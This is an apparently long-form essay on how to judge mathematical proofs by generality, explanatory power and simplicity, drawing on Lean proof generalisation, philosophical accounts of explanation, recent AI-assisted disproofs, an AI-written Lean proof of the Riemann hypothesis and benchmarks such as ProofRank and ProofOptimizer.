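Deleting a hypothesis that a proof never uses makes the theorem more general, so a proof that assumes little often generalises too. But mathematicians can mean several things when they say that a proof generalises. They may mean that its theorem covers many objects, as Alpöge's covers Dirichlet L-functions as well as the zeta function. They may mean that the argument still works when its details change, so that a proof about the number 17 becomes a proof about every prime. Or they may mean that the method solves problems its author was not working on.

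A computer can help check how broad a theorem is and whether its proof still works when the particulars change. Once someone writes down how one theorem follows from another as a special case, a kernel can check the derivation, but not whether the extra cases matter to anyone. A program can also take a finished proof, replace a constant with a variable and work out which conditions the argument then needs. No program can tell when a proof appears whether its method will work elsewhere. Other people have to try it, which may take decades, and a method that nobody has reused may still work on a problem nobody has tried it on.

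### Replacing 17 with a variable

The square root of 17 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. The usual proof assumes that some fraction a/b equals √17, where a and b share no factor above 1, and derives a contradiction.

| Step | What it uses about 17 |
|---|---|
| √17 = a/b, so a² = 17b² | nothing |
| 17 divides a² | nothing |
| 17 divides a | 17 is prime |
| a = 17c for some c, so 17²c² = 17b², and 17c² = b² | 17 is not 0 |
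| 17 divides b², so 17 divides b | 17 is prime |
| a and b share the factor 17, a contradiction | 17 is not 1 |

A prime is never 0 or 1, so primality is the only condition the proof needs. Replacing 17 with n throughout gives a proof that √n is irrational for every prime n.

*Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements* (Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers, 2025) describes a Lean command that does this automatically. The command builds on an algorithm that Olivier Pons published in 2000. When a user gives it the formal proof about √17 and selects 17 as the number to generalise, it returns the theorem about primes and a proof of it. The kernel can check that proof, so the new theorem can't be a wrong guess, as it could be if a language model had proposed it from the pattern.

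The command first replaces each occurrence of 17 in the proof with a separate placeholder. It then looks for parts of the proof that establish something about 17 without containing the number, such as a citation of the fact that 17 is prime. The citation can't be adapted to an unknown number, so the command turns it into a hypothesis that the unknown number is prime.

Replacing one constant in a theorem with a variable can make another constant wrong. For example, two sets with 2 members each have at most 4 members between them. If the 2s in this theorem become m and n, the command compares the expressions that fail to match, finds the 4 and generalises it to m + n.

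Some of the placeholders may have to be equal, and the command identifies these by running Lean's type checker on the altered proof. For example, in the theorem that there are 3³ functions from a set of 3 members to a set of 3 members, every 3 first becomes a separate placeholder. The type checker then requires some of them to be equal, which gives the theorem that there are nᵐ functions from a set of m members to a set of n members. The remaining placeholders become the variables and hypotheses of the new theorem, and Lean infers its statement from the finished proof.

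Separate placeholders matter for a theorem such as "√17 + 17 is irrational". Pons's algorithm would replace both 17s with the same prime p. But the proof requires only the 17 under the root to be prime, so the other can be any whole number. The newer command finds the stronger theorem that √p + n is irrational for every prime p and whole number n.

### Different proofs, different generalisations

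The square root of 12 is also irrational, but the proof in the table can't show it. The proof assumes that n is prime, but it only uses the fact that whenever n divides a², n divides a. As Gandhi and colleagues note, this holds for exactly the numbers not divisible by any square above 1, so weakening the assumption to this condition extends the proof to √6 and √10. It still doesn't cover √12, because 12 divides 6² but not 6.

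Another proof that √12 is irrational does generalise. If √12 = a/b for whole numbers a and b, then a² = 12b². The prime 3 occurs an even number of times in the factorisation of a², because squaring doubles the number of times each prime occurs. It occurs an odd number of times in 12b², because 12 = 2² · 3 contributes one extra 3. This is impossible, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. The same argument works for √n whenever n is a positive whole number that is not a perfect square, since some prime must occur an odd number of times in the factorisation of n.

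Both proofs establish the same fact about 17, and only generalising them shows that one applies much more widely. Generalisability is therefore a more useful test for judging proofs than reverse mathematics, which gives the same result for every proof of a theorem.

The test can also locate a step that the proof doesn't explain. Gandhi and colleagues discuss a problem from the 1993 British Mathematical Olympiad: for a prime p above 3, let m = (4ᵖ − 1)/3, and show that 2^(m−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by m. For p = 5, m is 341. Since 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1023 = 3 × 341, the number 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1, and so does 2³⁴⁰, because 340 = 34 × 10. Every step carries over to other primes except the last, 340 = 34 × 10, which is just arithmetic. The best a generaliser can do is return the theorem with the added condition that 2p divides m − 1. This condition is always true (Fermat's little theorem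 gives most of it), but the case p = 5 gives no hint of the reason, so the added condition marks where a reader has learned that something is true without learning why.

Calculations done inside Lean are worse, because they can leave no trace in the finished proof. If a proof that 2 × 3 is even uses the fact that twice any number is even, the command can generalise the 3. But if Lean calculates that 2 × 3 is 6 and the proof uses the fact that 6 is even, the finished proof has no 3 to generalise.

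A proof that resists generalisation is therefore likely to contain calculations whose outcome the reader has to accept. That is some evidence of opacity, but the test would also flag many harmless proofs, because some of these calculations are as simple as checking that 6 is even. Passing the test is even weaker evidence of clarity. Gandhi and colleagues ran their command on a proof of Bézout's theorem, that the greatest common divisor of two integers x and y, with y not 0, can be written as hx + ky for some integers h and k. (For 6 and 10 it is 2 = 2·6 − 1·10.) The command found a more abstract setting in which the proof works, where one can divide with remainder and the remainder is always smaller than the divisor. Textbooks use the concept of a Euclidean domain for this. The command's version is more general, but few readers would find it clearer, because it is a list of sixteen conditions,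 including both 0 + a = a and a + 0 = a.

### Proofs that prove too much

Varying a proof can also expose a mistake. A careless author might write that 17 divides a because any number that divides a² also divides a. Nothing in this version depends on 17 being prime, or even on 17 not being a square, so the same argument would prove that √16 is irrational. But √16 is 4, so the argument must contain an error, even though √17 is irrational. Putting in a = 4 and b = 1 reveals the error, because 16 divides 4² but not 4. The correct proof fails at the same line when 16 replaces 17, because 16 is not prime.

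The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2008 list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong includes an approach that seems to yield something much stronger, and perhaps false, without the authors discussing it. In 2010 he recommended a version of this test for claimed proofs that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method of solution. One candidate is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be met when each involves three yes-or-no choices. With two choices per condition, the problem has a well-known fast solution, so an argument that 3-SAT is hard must fail somewhere when applied to the two-choice version. An author who can't say where it fails has probably made a mistake.

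The test can detect errors, but it can't detect opacity. If a kernel accepts a proof, any altered version that it also accepts proves another true theorem, so every formal proof passes, however unreadable. Another of Aaronson's signs of error, that a paper goes into technicalities without presenting a new idea, is closer to a test for opacity. It was good evidence of error as long as anyone with a real breakthrough could say what the idea was. But Alpöge's release consisted of 17 million lines of technicalities with no stated idea, and the theorem was true.

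Once a proof is known to be correct, asking where it would fail in other cases is still a good way to study it. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares the zeta function's main symmetry but has zeros off the line where the Riemann hypothesis would put them. Unlike the zeta function, it isn't a product with one factor for each prime. Any valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis must fail for this function, and finding the step where Alpöge's proof fails for it would teach a reader something about why the proof works.

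### Whether generality explains

In "Mathematical Explanation" (1978), the philosopher Mark Steiner based a theory of explanation on this kind of variation. He called a property characterising if it picks out one object from a family of similar objects. On his view, a proof explains when its result visibly depends on a characterising property of something the theorem mentions. If a different member of the family is put into the proof, the theorem should fail, or change in a way the proof accounts for.

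One of Steiner's examples was the square root of 2, with prime factorisation as the characterising property, and it extends easily to the numbers used here. The factorisation proof works for 12 because 3 occurs only once among its prime factors. It fails for 16 = 2⁴ because no prime occurs an odd number of times, and halving the number of 2s gives the root, 2² = 4, so the same argument explains both outcomes. The proof from primality works for 17 but fails for both 12 and 16, and doesn't show that √12 is irrational and √16 is rational. Most people would agree that the factorisation proof explains more, and here it is also more general.

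Steiner's theory is harder to apply where no natural family suggests itself. The intermediate value theorem says that a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must cross zero. Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that a standard proof of this theorem seems to leave nothing to explain, although it is unclear what the characterising property would be. A test based on Steiner's theory could therefore wrongly flag such a proof as opaque.

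In *Explanation* (2023), the logician Gilles Dowek proposes, more formally, that an explanation of a statement is a proof that first establishes a general statement "generically", without going through the cases one by one, and then specialises it. His main example is 12345679 × 36 = 444444444. Long multiplication proves it but leaves the row of 4s looking like a coincidence. A better proof starts from 12345679 × 9 = 111111111 and multiplies both sides by n, which gives a row of nine n's for any digit n from 1 to 9. The original statement is the case n = 4.

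Dowek adds that this only moves the puzzle to 12345679 × 9, and explains that product by dividing 111111111 by 9. At each step, the remainder n followed by the next 1 makes 10n + 1 = 9n + (n + 1), so the next digit of the answer is n and the next remainder is n + 1. The digits therefore count upwards until n is 8. Since 81 is exactly 9 × 9, the last digit is then 9, which is why 12345679 has no 8. The same argument works in any number base. Dowek concludes that the more general the intermediate statement, the more explanatory the proof.

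Dowek's definition classifies proofs by cases sensibly. The proof of the four colour theorem includes the general statement that every arrangement on the list is reducible, but establishes it by checking each one (1,482 in the shortened list he cites). By contrast, the proof that no whole number squared is 1800 has two cases, each with a general reason. Every number up to 42 is too small, since 42² = 1764, and every larger one is too big, since 43² = 1849. Testing the numbers from 0 to 42 individually would prove the same thing but explain much less. Dowek accepts that there is no sharp line between 2 cases and 1,482.

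But a worthless proof can meet the definition. Dowek gives 7678 × 3706 = 28,454,668 as a calculation with nothing to explain. Yet one can do the multiplication, then multiply both sides by n to prove generically that 7678 × 3706 × n = 28,454,668 × n for every n. Setting n = 1 gives back the original. This proof has exactly the same form as the one about the row of 4s, but nobody learns anything from it. The general statement about 12345679 helps because it covers the repeated digit, which is the feature that looked like a coincidence. Whether a general statement does that depends on what puzzled the reader, which a program cannot find in the proof.

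The Riemann proof is a more serious counterexample because it is genuinely general. The zeta function is the simplest Dirichlet L-function, so the Riemann hypothesis is a special case of Alpöge's wider theorem. There are infinitely many L-functions, so the wider proof can't work by checking each one. Specialising it gives a proof of the form that Dowek's definition requires, but when the code appeared, nobody could explain why either the hypothesis or the wider theorem was true.

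Dowek could reply that explanations are partial, as his own example shows. Deriving the Riemann hypothesis from the wider theorem does establish that the zeta function is not exceptional among L-functions. But everything mysterious about the Riemann hypothesis is equally mysterious for L-functions in general. A general theorem can explain its instances only as well as its own proof has been explained, and the theorem's breadth is not evidence that anyone has explained the proof.

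### Follow-up to the unit distance disproof

The best evidence on whether methods from AI proofs transfer comes from a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Given n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart? On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved his conjecture about the answer. Mathematicians immediately began reworking the proof and applying its ideas to other problems.

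Erdős had arranged the points in a square grid. Two grid points that are a steps apart in one direction and b in the other lie at distance √(a² + b²), so a distance occurs often if its square is a sum of two squares in many ways. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Counting both orders and all choices of sign, a grid point has 16 possible neighbours at distance √65. Multiplying 65 by 17 gives 1105, and there are 32 possible neighbours at distance √1105. Each new prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number. Rescaling the grid makes the chosen distance 1. This gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances among n points, for a constant c, and the extra exponent c/log log n shrinks to 0 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the extra exponent must shrink to 0 for any arrangement.

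OpenAI's model found arrangements for which it stays above a fixed positive number. Points in Erdős's grid correspond to complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model used larger systems of numbers, called number fields, which contain the roots of further equations. The degree of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its elements, so the field containing i has degree 2. In a suitable field of high degree, a single prime splits into many factors and can replace many of the primes used in Erdős's grid. The model could therefore keep its primes fixed and let the degree grow. Number theorists had already constructed fields with the required properties.

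Nine mathematicians published a shorter and somewhat more general proof within the month. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's version used several primes at once and had to balance their number against the difficulty of constructing the fields. It calls the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" at this point. Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed after reading the model's proof that one prime is enough. In July, Tao's blog post *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) described the old and new constructions using the same two parameters, the number of primes and the degree of the field. Erdős fixed the degree and increased the number of primes, and OpenAI's model did the reverse. A third construction, found with the Mythos AI, increases both and gives an intermediate result with less number theory.

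The first transfer to another problem also came in May. The sum-product conjecture says that for any finite set A of numbers, either the number of different sums of two members or the number of different products must be close to the maximum of roughly |A|², where |A| is the size of A. Keeping one count low pushes the other up. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) built sets in which both counts stay well below |A|². They write that the unit distance result inspired them to look again at fields of high degree.

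Bloom and colleagues started from an older example that beat |A|² only by a logarithmic factor, and rebuilt it in a field of degree d. There the number of products is at most |A|²/2ᵈ, while |A| is only about a constant raised to the power d. Dividing by 2ᵈ is therefore like dividing by a fixed power of |A|, which is enough to refute the conjecture for real numbers, though it may still hold for whole numbers. The proof was almost entirely human work and needed far less number theory than the unit distance disproof. They also adapted it to several other number systems, including finite fields.

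In *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (June 2026), Pohoata combined ingredients from both disproofs to refute a conjecture of György Elekes. Elekes had expected that if x and y each range over n real numbers, a polynomial in x and y takes nearly n² different values unless it has one of two special forms. Pohoata's counterexample comes from Q(x + y) + (x − y)², where Q is a product of primes. If 5 is one of those primes, the first term is divisible by 5, so the value leaves the same remainder on division by 5 as the square (x − y)². A square can leave only three of the five remainders: 0, 1 or 4. In a field of degree d where 5 splits completely, this restriction applies d times independently, so only a fraction (3/5)ᵈ of the possibilities remains.

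Pohoata named the two ways of multiplying a small saving. "Horizontal" amplification adds primes, and "vertical" amplification raises the degree. Tao adopted these terms in July. A name that fits several proofs is good evidence that people understand what those proofs have in common.

Some later work is less closely connected to the unit distance proof. The minimal distance problem is to choose n points in a square and a line through each, keeping every point as far as possible from all the other lines. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (Pohoata, 2026) shows that the best achievable distance shrinks roughly like n^(−2/3). Its proof uses a number field of high degree, but Pohoata points out that the field is used very differently than in the unit distance proof and stays fixed while the number of points grows. If the unit distance proof helped, it did so by making such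 fields an obvious thing to try.

The method also has known limits. Sawin found serious obstacles to extending it to two related problems, the minimum number of distinct distances among n points and unit distances in three dimensions. In the first problem, each prime contributes a factor only slightly above 1, which is too little to offset the loss introduced by the field. Sawin could work this out without attempting a full proof because he understood where the original gain came from.

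Alon and colleagues differ over how much they learned from the disproof. Thomas Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better. He thinks some will be disappointed that the disproof introduced no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Timothy Gowers suspects an expert could have reconstructed most of it from a few short hints, such as to look for a counterexample and let the degree grow. Arul Shankar calls it a very "human" proof.

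All these transfers began with a proof that experts could read within days and that fits on a few pages once simplified. They show that AI can produce methods other people reuse, but they are not evidence about opaque proofs. A transfer can also succeed before anyone understands the argument. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that an AI agent disproved the conjecture on its own, and that the human author then used AI models to help understand the agent's proofs.

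People can also reuse a theorem without its method. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for primes that is guaranteed to be right if the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's code supplied that guarantee at once, although nobody could follow the proof. Counting citations of a theorem would therefore be a poor way to measure whether its proof transfers. One has to look for papers that borrow a step of the argument, and it is too early to expect many for a proof released in November 2026.

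### Searching a proof for reusable principles

In *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise*, Chen (2026) tries to make this kind of reuse possible for an AI-assisted proof that is still largely undigested. Le Chen, a mathematician at Auburn University, published the book, which runs to more than 400 pages, in November. He chose the problem and decided which approaches to pursue, and language models in a research system he calls Amy drafted the proofs.

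The book determines how fast the average squared height of a wave grows when the wave is driven by random noise that is correlated over time. Earlier work had shown that the logarithm of this average grows at most like t², where t is time. Chen's theorem gives the exact rate, tᵏ with k = (4 − α − α₀)/(3 − α), where α and α₀ describe how the noise is correlated in space and in time. For example, k is 1.25 in one dimension with α = 1 and α₀ = ½.

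After the proofs were finished, Chen had Amy review them and the failed attempts for recurring constructions, essential assumptions, and principles that might apply elsewhere. In his view, such a principle should explain why several steps belong together and make a second problem easier to solve. People, not Amy, are to judge whether it does. He also expects that understanding the ideas would make the proof much shorter, since many estimates might follow from one principle, but he doesn't claim to have shortened it yet.

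A separate chapter records why each failed attempt looked attractive, where it fails, and what its failure does not rule out. One entry shows that discarding the geometry of the problem before adding up the terms loses the correct growth rate. Like running the √17 proof with 16, this identifies what an ingredient contributes by showing what goes wrong without it.

Chen says that no human had read the technical chapters in full when the book appeared, and that two of its four main theorems have not been verified in Lean. A principle extracted from such a proof could rest on a mistake. It could also sound unifying but be of no use in proofs, and we would only find that out by applying it to another problem. The book's first candidate principles point towards a general method for random evolution equations, but Chen lists the extensions as still to be tested.

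## Brevity and simplicity

Like Chen, many mathematicians expect a very long proof to become much shorter once people understand it, because someone who sees why a theorem holds can usually tell which steps are unnecessary. If they are right, an unusually long proof is probably one that nobody has understood yet. Length would also be a convenient flag because a program can measure it by counting lines, without any mathematical analysis.

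### Hilbert's cancelled problem

David Hilbert drew up a list of 23 unsolved problems for the 1900 International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, and had planned a 24th on the simplicity of proofs. Rüdiger Thiele, a historian of mathematics, later found it in one of Hilbert's notebooks in Göttingen. In Thiele's translation, published in *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem* (2003), the task was to find "criteria of simplicity", or to prove that certain proofs are the simplest possible.

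Hilbert believed that under given conditions there is only one simplest proof, and that in good cases one can find it by counting steps. An algebraic calculation uses each law, such as a + b = b + a, a definite number of times, and he thought one could count the steps of a proof in elementary geometry in the same way. One of his examples was the Pythagorean theorem.

That example shows how much depends on the "given conditions". In a right-angled triangle with short sides a and b and longest side c, the perpendicular from the right angle to c cuts c into two pieces, p next to a and q next to b. It also cuts the triangle into two smaller ones with the same angles as the original. Matching sides are therefore in the same ratio, so a/c = p/a and b/c = q/b. This gives a² = cp and b² = cq, and adding them gives a² + b² = c(p + q) = c².

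The similar-triangles proof of the Pythagorean theorem is very short if the reader already accepts that triangles with the same angles have sides in the same ratio. Euclid couldn't use that fact when he proved the theorem near the end of Book I of the *Elements*, because he develops the theory of ratios in Book V and applies it to triangles in Book VI. His Book I proof compares areas and is longer, but it is the shorter of the two if the theory of ratios is counted as part of the argument.

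Thiele calls simplicity a highly subjective criterion, since deciding which proof is simplest takes interpretation. In his notebook, Hilbert also suggested a way to compare two proofs of a theorem without deciding which is simpler. He wanted mathematicians to keep working until they could derive each proof from the other, or until they could see exactly which conditions and tools each one used. This is easy to do for the Pythagorean theorem, and a reader learns more from it than from a count of steps.

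Hilbert told his Paris audience that the effort to be rigorous forces mathematicians to find simpler methods. That holds for people because they get lost in long arguments. But a proof assistant's kernel checks the last of 17 million lines as reliably as the first, so an author who uses a proof assistant can be completely rigorous without simplifying anything.

### The Robbins proof

Thiele and Larry Wos, a pioneer of automated reasoning, brought the problem to that field in an article also called *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem* (2002). Wos had spent years using automated provers, programs that search for proofs, to find shorter proofs of known theorems. One of his methods was to forbid one step of a known proof and have the program search for a proof without it.

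Wos often warned that shortening each part of a proof may not shorten the whole. Suppose a lemma has a three-step proof and a four-step proof, and the four-step proof also establishes a fact that the rest of the argument needs. Choosing the three-step proof saves one step, but the author then has to prove that fact separately. In 2018 Michael Kinyon, an algebraist who works with automated theorem provers, wrote that the proofs they find first are far from optimal by any measure of simplicity. He left open what a reasonable measure would be.

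The most famous proof from this line of work was short, and people still found it hard to understand. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra, a system that obeys the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". Two of the equations state that the order and the bracketing of a sum don't matter. The third is

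n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Ordinary logic satisfies this equation. The left side means that "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true, which happens exactly when x is true. The hard part was deriving all the laws of logic from the three equations. Alfred Tarski and others tried for decades without success.

In 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture after about eight days of searching. Steve Winker had already shown that it was enough to find two elements c and d with n(c + d) = n(c), and EQP proved that they exist. Its derivation fits on a page, and a patient reader can check every line by hand. But the lines are deeply nested strings of symbols, and the reader can't see why anyone would write them down before knowing that they work. Louis Kauffman later reworked the argument in a notation of nested boxes so that people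 could follow it.

A flag based on length would have missed the Robbins proof. The proof is also short partly because it takes Winker's result as given.

### What counts as given

Definitions can shorten a text even more than lemmas do. Let a₁ stand for x + x, a₂ for a₁ + a₁, and so on up to a₂₀. These definitions take twenty short lines, but a₂₀ written out in full contains 1,048,576 copies of x.

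The length of a proof also depends on the logic used. In "A Curious Inference" (1987), the logician George Boolos presented an inference that can be proved in about a page in second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties of objects. The inference is also valid in first-order logic, which allows statements about all objects but not about all their properties, but every first-order proof of it is too long for anyone ever to write down.

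A proof may be long only because nobody has tried to shorten it, and even when everyone agrees on the rules, it's usually impossible to tell how much shorter it could be. A computer could in principle check every shorter text, because there are only finitely many. But each extra character multiplies the number of texts, so the search is feasible only for tiny proofs.

Alpöge's code is an extreme example of how a proof's length depends on what counts as given. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the treemap of the original release, a single file, Main.lean, proves the hypothesis by citing theorems from the other files. The proof is tiny if those theorems count as given, 17 million lines long if only Mathlib does, and longer if nothing does.

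### Shortening the Riemann proof

Volunteers first tried to shorten Alpöge's code by deleting what it didn't use. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes the rh-trim project, which looked for code the final theorems never cite. Removing it would have saved about 8% at most, and the reduced version never compiled. Part of the reason is visible in the treemap, where every file except Main.lean is imported by at least one other. No file was therefore obviously unnecessary, though some may still have been, since a file can import another without using it.

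The project also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, or a little over a million lines. The rest builds the tools for that argument, and much of it is established mathematics that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Less of the release was therefore unfamiliar to experts than its length suggested.

On 25 November, five days after the original release, the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau published *grh-lean* (2026), which he describes as a short proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein confirms that both of its editions prove the same five theorems as the original, with identical statements.

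| Version | Lines of code | All lines | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 15 million | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

The middle column includes comments and blank lines. Sernau's figure of 15 million for the original presumably leaves out blank lines. Headlines that compared 17.4 million with 76,000 mixed the two ways of counting, but the compact edition is more than 150 times shorter than the original in either column.

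Sernau described the method only roughly, according to Jay. He replaced definitions with what they stand for until he had one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then packed the result back into definitions. This let him simplify across the boundaries between files. Wos's warning explains why that would help, since someone who shortens one file at a time can't see that a fact proved there would save work elsewhere. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, and in one of them Sernau removed everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a statement about divisibility in number systems built from roots of 1.

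The new version also compiles faster, so the saving is not just a matter of layout. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer once Mathlib is in place. Other people were working toward similar results. One developer, using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription, said they had covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines when Sernau's version appeared.

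Three days after the release, Alpöge wrote on X that he had aimed for length, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. "I find big number extremely hilarious", he wrote in the posts, which Landymore quotes. He added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

Sernau's compact version counts against using length as a flag. The crude million-line test correctly catches Alpöge's version, though partly because the author found a large number funny. It would have passed Sernau's version five days later. That would have been a miss, because according to the notes that accompany the new code, as Jay reports them, no mathematician had read it through and no paper explained it. Claude wrote all of the code and its documentation, while people supplied direction and suggestions.

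The two editions also show that shorter code isn't necessarily easier to read, even for the people who wrote it. The edition Sernau's team wrote for readability has four times as much code as the one they wrote for brevity, along with a large amount of documentation.

People began summarising the original despite its length. By 22 November, three days before the short version came out, Rubinstein had posted a 265-page working guide to the proof for the zeta function, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces this inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright.

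The RH atlas gives an even shorter outline, in three sentences. First, number theory gives an upper bound, barely above √x, for certain sums over primes on arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. Second, analysis shows that any zero to the right of the line with real part ½ would contradict that bound. Third, the zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

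An analytic number theorist would find the second and third steps familiar. According to the atlas, the difficult step is the first, which uses chains of about √x theta lifts (which turn one highly symmetric function into another) and several other advanced tools. The outline is much more useful to a reader than the number 17,374,215 because it shows which part still needs explaining.

### Measuring simplicity with ProofRank

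Counting lines of code is a crude way to measure simplicity. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProofRank, a benchmark with several finer measures for proofs in ordinary language. It has 382 high-school competition problems in algebra, geometry, combinatorics, number theory and calculus. Each problem has a definite final answer, which makes solutions easier to check, but the models also had to write a complete proof. The main comparison covers 13 models.

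Petrov and colleagues measured concision by how much a proof could be shortened rather than by its raw length, because some problems need longer proofs than others. They asked a strong language model to shorten each proof as far as possible without changing its logic, then divided the original word count by the new one. A 420-word proof that can be cut to 120 words, for example, has a compressibility ratio of 3.5. A ratio near 1 means there was almost nothing to cut. For each problem, they compared the ratios of two models' proofs and counted the proof with the lower ratio as more concise, unless the ratios were within 10% of each other.

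Two other measures use a language model to compare two correct proofs of the same problem. For what Petrov and colleagues call computational ease, the model picks the proof that depends less on heavy calculation or long lists of cases. In a separate comparison for cognitive simplicity, it picks the proof that is easier to follow, based on how advanced the techniques are and how many non-obvious connections the reader has to make.

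Each model has a rating, like a chess player's, based on these results. A model rated d points above another wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)), before correcting for the judge's bias towards whichever proof comes first. On cognitive simplicity, 242 points separate the best of the 13 models from the worst, so the best would win about 65% of the time. On conciseness, the gap is more than 1,800 points, which gives the best model a win rate of about 99%.

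DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro the least concise, averaging 3.5 times the necessary length. Gemini often restated the goal, spelled out steps in great detail and repeated the result before giving the final answer. In geometry, many models preferred to calculate with coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's correct geometry solutions used an approach that didn't match any of the human solutions collected for comparison.

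Two further measures apply to a model rather than a single proof. Diversity is the variety of methods a model uses when it solves the same problem four times. Adaptivity is how often it succeeds when told to use a particular method. Adaptivity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the models. This is unsurprising, because an attempt counts only if the proof is correct. The other four measures had correlations with accuracy of between 0.2 and 0.4. With 13 models, correlations that small could easily arise by chance, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how simple its correct proofs are.

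ProofRank's compressibility ratio is a good measure of padding, but padding is only one thing that can make a proof hard to learn from. EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture has almost nothing to cut, so it would score very well. The ratio also misses roundabout arguments, because the shortened proof has to follow the same logic. Sernau went further by replacing whole arguments. The cognitive simplicity measure comes closer to measuring opacity, but it is based on a language model's ratings of proofs for competition problems that people already know how to solve.

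### Simple proofs that are wrong

Petrov and colleagues compared only correct proofs. They checked the final answer and then asked a language model whether the written argument was complete. They tested this filter on a sample of 200 solutions against a stronger model's judgements, resolved the disagreements by hand, and found that the filter was right 93.5% of the time.

They then repeated the comparison without the filter. The five most accurate models scored lower in 18 of 20 cases (five models on four measures, excluding adaptivity). The two exceptions were the conciseness ratings of the two wordiest Gemini models. The other eight models scored higher in 26 of 32 cases.

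| Model | Accuracy | Rating, correct proofs only | Rating, all proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1609 | 1233 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1566 | 1311 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1636 | 1335 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 34.3% | 1151 | 1477 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 990 | 1305 |

When wrong proofs are counted along with correct ones, Step-3.5-Flash rises from seventh place to first. By the rating formula, GPT-5.6 Sol's proof would beat Step-3.5-Flash's about 76% of the time when both are correct, but only about 35% of the time when wrong proofs are included. Petrov and colleagues found that many of Step-3.5-Flash's wrong solutions were high-level arguments that skipped the difficulty. A proof that leaves out the hard part has less calculation, fewer steps and fewer ideas to follow, so it scores well on every measure of simplicity.

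Asking for simplicity can also cause errors. When Petrov and colleagues told models to be as brief as possible, the median model gained more than 1,100 points for conciseness but lost 10.9 percentage points of accuracy, and the worst affected lost 31.7. To save words, models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. A milder request produced 57% of the gain in conciseness with about half the loss of accuracy. Asking for less calculation reduced the median model's accuracy even less, by 2.3 points.

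Elegance can't replace verification. Someone who picks the most elegant of several unchecked AI proofs may well pick one that is elegant because it's missing a necessary step. Formal proofs avoid this danger because the proof assistant's kernel rejects any version with a missing step. Developers can then train a model to produce short formal proofs without rewarding it for false ones.

### Training a model to shorten proofs

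*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) aims to shorten AI-generated Lean proofs. Developers reward AI provers only for correctness, so training does not discourage redundant steps. One AI system's Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the same proof in ordinary language.

Gu and colleagues measured length in tokens, which are roughly the words and symbols of Lean code. Comments and line breaks don't count, and a long name counts the same as a short one. They started with about 145,000 machine-made proofs and had a fairly small language model generate four shorter versions of each. If the shortest version that Lean accepted was at least 20% shorter than the original, it became training data for the next round. In a second kind of training, the model's reward was the fraction of the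 proof it had removed, or zero if the new proof failed.

To shorten a new proof, the system first deletes commands that have no effect. It then generates many shorter versions, keeps the shortest one that Lean accepts and starts again from there. This cut the average proof from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems. On harder problems from the Putnam, a university competition, the average fell from 1,468 tokens to 811, and one proof went from 1,097 to 76. The average reduction per proof was 87% on miniF2F and 57% on the Putnam problems. The longest proofs, which people most need help with, shrank the least.

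Gu and colleagues argue that long, convoluted proofs are hard for people to understand and so offer limited insight. But the benefits they measured are for computers. A model trained on the shortened proofs did 2% better on miniF2F, and 28% of the proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast.

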